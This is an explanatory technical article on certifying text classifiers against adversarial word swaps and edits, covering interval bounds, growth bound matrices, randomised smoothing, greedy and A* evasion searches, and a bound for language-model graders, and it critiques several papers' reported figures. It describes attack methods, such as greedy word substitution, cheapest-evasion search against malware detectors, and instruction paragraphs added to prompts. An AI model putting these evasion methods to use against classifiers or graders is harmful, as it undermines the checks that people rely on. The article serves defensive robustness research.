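To get the lowest value of a weighted sum, IBP uses the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight. It does the opposite to get the highest value.

1. The first unit receives between $2 \times 0.8 - 0.9 = 0.7$ and $2 \times 1.2 - 0.5 = 1.9$.
2. The second unit receives between $0.8 - 0.9 = -0.1$ and $1.2 - 0.5 = 0.7$.
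3. After the ReLUs, the ranges are 0.7 to 1.9 and 0 to 0.7.
4. The margin is therefore at least $0.7 - 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.2$.

This certifies that no allowed swap can bring the margin to zero, but the bound is loose. The true margins at the three words are 1.2, 0.9 and 1.4. The bound is lower because IBP combines the lowest value of the first unit with the highest value of the second, which occur at opposite corners of the box. If the constant were −0.3 instead of 0.2, IBP would give −0.3 and certify nothing, although all three margins would still be at least 0.4. Each layer of a deeper network adds more looseness of this kind.

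IBP covers every combination of swaps in one pass. In a review of 200 words with eight synonyms each, the attacker can choose from about $10^{191}$ texts, but IBP puts a box around each word and needs only about twice the computation of an ordinary run.

Because the ranges are loose for ordinary networks, developers usually train the network to keep them narrow, which lowers its accuracy. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) test two small networks on IMDB, a collection of film reviews. They use a convolutional network (CNN), which scans short windows of words, and a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads the text in both directions. IBP training lowered the CNN's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89.7% to 81.7%, and the BiLSTM's from 89.1% to 77.6%.

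### Bounding the derivative over the whole region

Bouri and Saoud propose a cheaper alternative, the Growth Bound Matrix. Its entry $M_{ij}$ is a number that the derivative of output $i$ with respect to input $j$ never exceeds in size, anywhere in the region. Adding up the derivative along the line from $x$ to $x+\delta$ then gives

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|.$$

The argument is the same as for a certificate from the steepest gradient in a ball, but each input feature has its own limit.

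In the example above, the margin's derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 1 when the second unit is on and 2 when it is off. With respect to $x_2$ it is 0 or −1. The matrix entries are therefore 2 and 1. Within the box, $x_1$ can move by 0.2 and $x_2$ by 0.4, so the margin is at least $1.2 - 2 \times 0.2 - 1 \times 0.4 = 0.4$.

| Calculation | Lowest margin | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the original word | 1.0 | estimate, too high |
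| True margins of the three words | 0.9 | exact |
| Growth Bound Matrix | 0.4 | certificate |
| Interval bound propagation | 0.2 | certificate |

The gradient at the original word is (1, 0), because the second unit is on there. It misses the steeper slope that begins where that unit switches off. (The matrix isn't always tighter than IBP. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ at $x = 2$, where $x$ may drop to 0, IBP finds the true minimum of 0 and the matrix gives −1.)

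Bouri and Saoud derive the matrix for a convolutional layer, an LSTM cell and a cell of S4, a recurrent model whose cells are linear. For S4, the derivative is constant, so the entries are exact. For the convolutional layer, they use the largest weight that can multiply a given input. For the LSTM, they compute a range for each gate's input, then a range for each gate's slope, and combine these ranges. During training, they add the sum of the matrix's entries to the loss.

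The attacker in their set-up can replace any number of words, each with one of its eight nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in a public set of embeddings. This table gives the accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews and the lowest accuracy under three word-swap attacks:

| Training | CNN, unaltered | CNN, attacked | BiLSTM, unaltered | BiLSTM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7% | 0.6% | 89.1% | 0.2% |
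| IBP | 81.7% | 75.9% | 77.6% | 67.5% |
| Growth Bound Matrix | 90.2% | 76.3% | 89.6% | 76.8% |

This looks very good as a training method. It doesn't reduce accuracy on unaltered reviews, and one round of BiLSTM training took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes with IBP.

It is much weaker as a certificate. Bouri and Saoud report a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, but that number is the accuracy under one of the three attacks, a search called PSO. Under another attack, the same networks scored 76.3% and 76.8%. A certified accuracy can't be higher than the accuracy under any attack that stays within the allowed changes. Getting a certified figure would require subtracting the matrix's bound from each review's margin and counting the reviews whose margin stays positive, and they give no such count. The IBP figures in the table are also accuracies under attack, so they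 are upper limits on the certified accuracy only if the attacks kept to the allowed synonyms.

For the LSTM, Bouri and Saoud compute the matrix only for the last cell in each direction, but a swap early in the review also passes through every later cell. A certificate for that swap has to multiply the bounds of all those cells. If each cell could amplify a change by 10%, the bound would grow by a factor of about $10^{21}$ over the 512 words they allow per review.

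Their largest model uses a frozen 12-layer BERT to supply the embeddings for a small classifier. It kept 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler, another word-swap attack, while ordinary BERT kept 10.3%. But the matrix describes only the small classifier. Swapping one word can change BERT's vectors at every position, and there is no bound on how much.

An appendix also incorrectly uses the largest entry of the matrix as a Lipschitz constant for the L-infinity norm, which can make a certified radius too large. The correct constant is the largest row sum. For the function $x_1 + x_2$, both entries are 1, but raising both inputs by 1 raises the output by 2.

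### Adding a bound on curvature

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, extend the method with a limit $T_{ijk}$ on each second derivative. Their lower bound on an output is

$$F_i(x) - \sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|.$$

The first two terms are already a valid lower bound, so subtracting the third only makes it looser. A curvature limit is useful when we combine it with the gradient at the original input, not with the steepest gradient in the region. Take the earlier example with a margin of 2, a gradient norm of 4 and a curvature of at most 8. At a distance of 0.25, the gradient norm is at most 6. The lower limits on the margin are then:

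- gradient at the input plus curvature: $2 - 4 \times 0.25 - 4 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$
- steepest gradient alone: $2 - 6 \times 0.25 = 0.5$
- steepest gradient plus curvature, as in S-GBT: $2 - 6 \times 0.25 - 4 \times 0.25^2 = 0.25$

The curvature limits also take far more memory. For one LSTM cell with 300 inputs and 64 units, the matrix $M$ has about 27,000 entries and $T$ has 11.7 million.

Bouri and colleagues report large gains in robustness, but these seem to come from comparing percentages of different sets of questions. Their best result is 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" for a CNN that sorts Yahoo Answers questions by topic, compared with 67.3% for the older method. The 90.7% is a share of only the questions that the CNN classified correctly before the attack, which were 63.3% of the total. As a share of all questions, it is about 57%. The 67.3% comes unchanged from the 2025 paper,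 where it seems to be a share of all sampled questions. If so, the new method is about 10 percentage points worse here, not 23 points better. The same correction makes it worse in all twelve comparisons of the two methods, though by only about one point in the closest case.

Penalising curvature may still make networks harder to attack, but these figures don't show it. They are also, once again, accuracies under attack.

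### Voting over random versions of a text

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier that runs the network on many randomly altered copies of the text and takes a majority vote. It uses only the network's outputs. In one variant, each copy has most of its words hidden.

Suppose a review has 100 words, each version shows a random ten of them, and the attacker swaps $r$ words. If none of the swapped words is visible, the version is identical to one made from the original review, so the network's vote is the same. The vote share of the winning class can therefore fall by at most the probability that a swapped word is visible:

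| Words swapped | No swapped word visible | Largest fall in vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 10.0 points |
| 2 | 80.9% | 19.1 points |
| 5 | 58.4% | 41.6 points |
| 6 | 52.2% | 47.8 points |
| 7 | 46.7% | 53.3 points |

If the correct class wins 95% of the votes, it keeps at least 53.4% after any five swaps, whatever the replacement words are, so the prediction is certified against five swaps. Even a unanimous vote can't certify seven. Hiding more words could certify more swaps, but the network would then have to classify each review from even less text.

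The bound is loose because it assumes the vote changes on every version where a swapped word is visible. The vote share is also an estimate from a sample. If all 1,000 random versions get the same vote, we can be 99.9% confident that the true share is above 99.3%. So the certificate needs about a thousand runs per text and has a small chance of being wrong.

Another variant replaces every word with a random synonym. If a word and its replacement share 80% of their synonyms, the two texts produce the same random word at that position with a probability of up to 80%. The probability that they match at every swapped position is then at most $0.8^3 \approx 51\%$ for three swaps and 41% for four. A near-unanimous vote can therefore certify at most three swaps.

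Bouri and Saoud compare three smoothing methods on BERT, again measuring accuracy under TextFooler rather than certified accuracy. Accuracy was 84.4% with Text-CRS, 22.0% with RanMASK, which hides words, and 9.5% with SAFER, which draws synonyms. SAFER's result was slightly lower than that of BERT with no defence. These results don't necessarily contradict any certificate, because TextFooler may swap more words than a certificate covers or use words outside the defender's synonym lists. Bouri and Saoud criticise most certified defences for assuming that the defender knows the attacker's list of synonyms.

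### Insertions and deletions

IBP puts a box around the word at each position. If the attacker inserts a word at the start, every later word shifts by one position and may fall outside the box there. Growth Bound Matrices have the same limitation, and both papers on them restrict the method to changes that preserve the text's length.

Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and swaps needed to turn one text into another. If a single edit to any text changes the margin by at most $L$, then $k$ edits change it by at most $kL$. A prediction with margin $m$ therefore can't be changed by fewer than $m/L$ edits. This is a Lipschitz certificate that uses edit distance instead of a norm, and it doesn't require the steps to be small. But $L$ has to hold for every text that the attacker might pass through. Testing all single edits of the original text isn't enough, because one edit can change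 the effect of another.

For some networks we can find $L$ by counting. Suppose the margin is a constant plus the sum of the scores of all three-letter windows, with each score between 0 and 1. Replacing a letter changes at most three windows. Inserting one breaks up at most two windows and creates at most three, and deleting one does the reverse. In each case the margin changes by at most 3, so $L = 3$. A margin of 10 therefore certifies three edits after a single run of the model. The count works because each letter affects only a few windows. In a language model with attention, one inserted token can affect every later position, so we can't find $L$ this way.

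The ARC method certifies LSTMs against a programmed list of text changes by enclosing the results in boxes. According to Bouri and Saoud, it is effective for only up to two word substitutions.

### When greedy search comes with a guarantee

A greedy search makes the single most harmful change, then the next most harmful, and so on. It normally gives no guarantee about the combinations it skips, but it does give one if the changes have diminishing returns. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) studies when they do.

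Let $f(S)$ be the highest score for the wrong class that an attacker can reach by changing only the words in the set $S$. This function is submodular if adding a word to a set never helps more than adding the same word to a smaller set contained in it:

$$f(S \cup \{w\}) - f(S) \ge f(T \cup \{w\}) - f(T) \quad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T.$$

If an attacker may change $k$ words and the changes have diminishing returns, greedy search achieves at least $1 - 1/e \approx 63\%$ of the largest possible gain. At any point in the search, making all $k$ changes from the best possible attack would close the remaining gap to the best score. Because returns diminish, at least one of those changes would close at least $1/k$ of the gap on its own, and the greedy choice does at least as well. Each step therefore leaves at most $1 - 1/k$ of the gap, so after $k$ steps at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the original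 gap remains, which is always less than $1/e \approx 37\%$.

Lei and colleagues use this guarantee to justify an attack, but it can also certify robustness. If five greedy swaps lower a margin by 1.1, no five swaps can lower it by more than $1.1/0.632 = 1.74$, so a margin of 2 is safe. If they lower it by 1.5, the limit is 2.37, and the bound can't show whether a margin of 2 is safe. For a text of 200 words with 15 replacements each, five greedy steps take about 15,000 model runs.

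The guarantee fails completely without diminishing returns. For the earlier margin $0.5 - x_1x_2$, greedy search starting at $(0,0)$ gains nothing from flipping either flag alone, although flipping both changes the prediction. Lei and colleagues also show that finding the best attack is NP-hard in general, even for some convex classifiers.

They state that $f$ is submodular for two types of text classifier. The first is a CNN without dropout or a softmax, under these conditions:

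- the windows of words don't overlap
- the final layer has no negative weights
- the attacker only uses replacements that don't lower the response of any filter

These conditions don't seem to be enough. Suppose one filter adds the values of the two words in each window, and the network outputs the larger total. The first window's total is 0 and the second's is 1.5. Swapping either word in the first window adds 1 to its total. Either swap alone leaves the output at 1.5, but both together raise it to 2, so the second swap raises the output more after the first than it would alone. The result does hold if each window contains one word and each word has a single permitted replacement.

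The second type is a recurrent network whose hidden state is a single number, with positive weights on that state and an activation function that rises ever more slowly. This excludes the ReLU, and the sigmoid and tanh qualify only where their inputs are positive. The proof idea is sound for these networks because each change pushes later activations towards the flatter part of the function, which reduces the effect of the other changes.

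The classifiers that Lei and colleagues attacked were a CNN with windows of three words and an LSTM with 512 hidden units. The LSTM is outside the theorem, and so is the CNN, which used dropout even when classifying. The 63% guarantee therefore doesn't apply to either. On the CNN, they compared three searches that could each change up to 20% of the words:

| Data | Greedy, exact tests | Linear estimate only | Gradient picks words, exact tests pick replacements |
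|---|---|---|---|
| News | 28.4% | 12.8% | 45.4% |
| Emails | 24.9% | 3.4% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 45.0% | 9.1% | 55.9% |

The linear estimate did poorly because it predicted the effect of many swaps from one gradient. The search in the last column uses the gradient only to find the five words to which the score is most sensitive, then tests combinations of replacements for them. It took about a fifth to a third as long as plain greedy search, which missed many attacks. Lei and colleagues think the random dropout is partly responsible for the misses, since its noise can hide the effect of a single swap.

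### Smoothness for categorical data

*Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data* (Bao, Han and colleagues, ICLR 2022) shows that an efficient greedy search can certify any measurable classifier that meets "a mild smoothness constraint", even though certification for categorical inputs is NP-hard in general. The paper applies the method to deep networks on real data from safety-critical uses. The method is meant to certify robustness, unlike the later IGSG training penalty.

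Whether such a constraint really is mild depends on how strictly it limits interactions between features. A simple calculation shows how smoothness can help. Suppose the curvature of the margin is at most $K$ everywhere between the valid inputs. The linearisation error is then at most $K/2$ for one flip and $kK/2$ for $k$ flips. If we measure the effect of each flip exactly and add up the $k$ largest drops, the true drop for any $k$ flips can exceed this sum by at most

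$$\frac{kK}{2} + k\,\frac{K}{2} = kK.$$

With a margin of 2, $K = 0.1$ and the five largest drops totaling 1.2, no five flips can lower the margin by more than 1.7. Computing this bound for 1,000 flags takes 1,001 runs, while testing every set of five would take 8.25 trillion. But with $K = 8$, as in the earlier example, the allowance alone is 40, so the certificate is useless. The method also needs a proven value of $K$, which is hard to get for a deep network.

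### Finding the cheapest evasion exactly

Kulynych and colleagues represent the allowed inputs as nodes in a graph. Each edge is a permitted change from one input to another, and its length can be a number of flips or an amount of money. The shortest path from the original input to one that the detector gets wrong is an attack, and its length is a robustness certificate because no shorter path leads to an error.

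To avoid exploring the whole map, they use A* search, a standard shortest-route method. For each input it reaches, A* adds the distance so far to a lower bound on the distance remaining, then continues from the input with the smallest total. Suppose an app has a margin of 6.5 under a linear detector, and four flips lower it by 4, 3, 2 and 1. No flip lowers the margin by more than 4, so the number of flips still needed is at least the current margin divided by 4.

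| Flips made | Margin left | Cost so far | Lower limit on the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 1.625 |
| −3 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.875 | 1.875 |
| −2 | 4.5 | 1 | 1.125 | 2.125 |
| −1 | 5.5 | 1 | 1.375 | 2.375 |
| −4 and −3 | −0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A* continues from the first row and finds the evasion in the last row, with a total of 2. It must also check the second row, whose total is lower, but finds no better evasion there. It can then stop without continuing from the other two rows, because any evasion through them has a total above 2.

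A* is only guaranteed to find the lowest-cost evasion if its estimate of the remaining cost is never too high. Kulynych and colleagues prove that any lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary in continuous space meets this condition, as long as the cost of a change is its length in the same norm. A continuous certificate can therefore guide a search over discrete inputs, even when its radius is below one flip and certifies nothing by itself. The first-order radius of a nonlinear network isn't safe for this purpose. For the one-flag sigmoid detector it was 7.4 flips, although one flip was enough to evade detection, and an overestimate like this can make A* return an evasion that isn't the lowest-cost one.

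The search can still take a very long time if the lower limits are close to zero, because A* then has to examine every input that costs less to reach than the answer. Multiplying the lower limits by a factor such as 3 usually speeds up the search, and the evasion it finds then costs at most three times the minimum. If that evasion costs 12, for example, no evasion costs less than 4.

Gradient attacks on malware detectors fit the same framework. They keep only one candidate input at a time, so they are fast but can't rule out a closer evasion. For a linear detector with independent flips that each add the same distance, flipping the features with the steepest slopes first gives the closest evasion. Exact search is more useful when changes add different distances or depend on one another. Kulynych and colleagues found exact distances for Twitter accounts using a linear detector, for which the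 continuous distance is easy to compute.

These are the requirements of the main methods:

| Method | Allowed changes | What must hold | Cost for one input | Largest model in the tests above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Listed synonyms at any positions | A range for every layer | About two runs | BiLSTM |
| Growth Bound Matrix | Listed synonyms at any positions | Derivative limits for the whole network | One run, once the matrix is known | BERT, but the bound covers only the classifier on top |
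| Smoothing by hiding words | A few swaps to any words | A clear majority in the vote | About 1,000 runs | BERT |
| Greedy search | A fixed number of listed changes | Diminishing returns | Thousands of runs | 512-unit LSTM, outside the proof |
| A* search | Any changes with known costs | Lower limits that are never too high | Up to every allowed input | Linear detector |

### Bounding vulnerability by measured robustness

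Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a PhD thesis, proposes a bound for much larger systems. One application is a language model that grades the answers of other models. If $h$ is the system's decision rule and always gives the same answer to the same input, then

$$V(h) \le 1 - R_{\text{class}}(h).$$

Here $V$ is the system's vulnerability to attack, and $R_{\text{class}}$ is the expected probability that its decision stays the same under small changes to the input. If that probability is 0.9, the vulnerability is at most 0.1.

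The bound uses no derivatives, so it can be applied to tokens. But it depends heavily on how we choose the small changes. Suppose each text has 100 neighbours and exactly one changes the decision. A random neighbour keeps the same decision 99% of the time, but an attacker who can search the neighbours will always find the one that changes it. The bound can hold only if $R_{\text{class}}$ accounts for the changes the attacker would choose, and measuring that is as hard as finding the best attack.

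Attack tests don't provide the lower limit on $R_{\text{class}}$ that the bound needs. Maloyan points out that one minus an attack's measured success rate estimates an upper limit. His own attack succeeded in up to 73.8% of cases against Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model. This suggests that $R_{\text{class}}$ is at most 26.2%, so the bound allows a vulnerability of 73.8% or more, which the attack had already shown. A vote among seven different models lowered the success rate to 19.3%, but he notes that the theorem behind such votes concerns accuracy and doesn't by itself establish robustness.

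Maloyan proves the bound only for localised attacks, which make only small changes to the input. For all other attacks, he fits a model to measured data, which gives no guarantee. The lack of a guarantee matters a great deal for language models, because an attacker can add a whole paragraph of instructions to a prompt rather than stay close to the original text.
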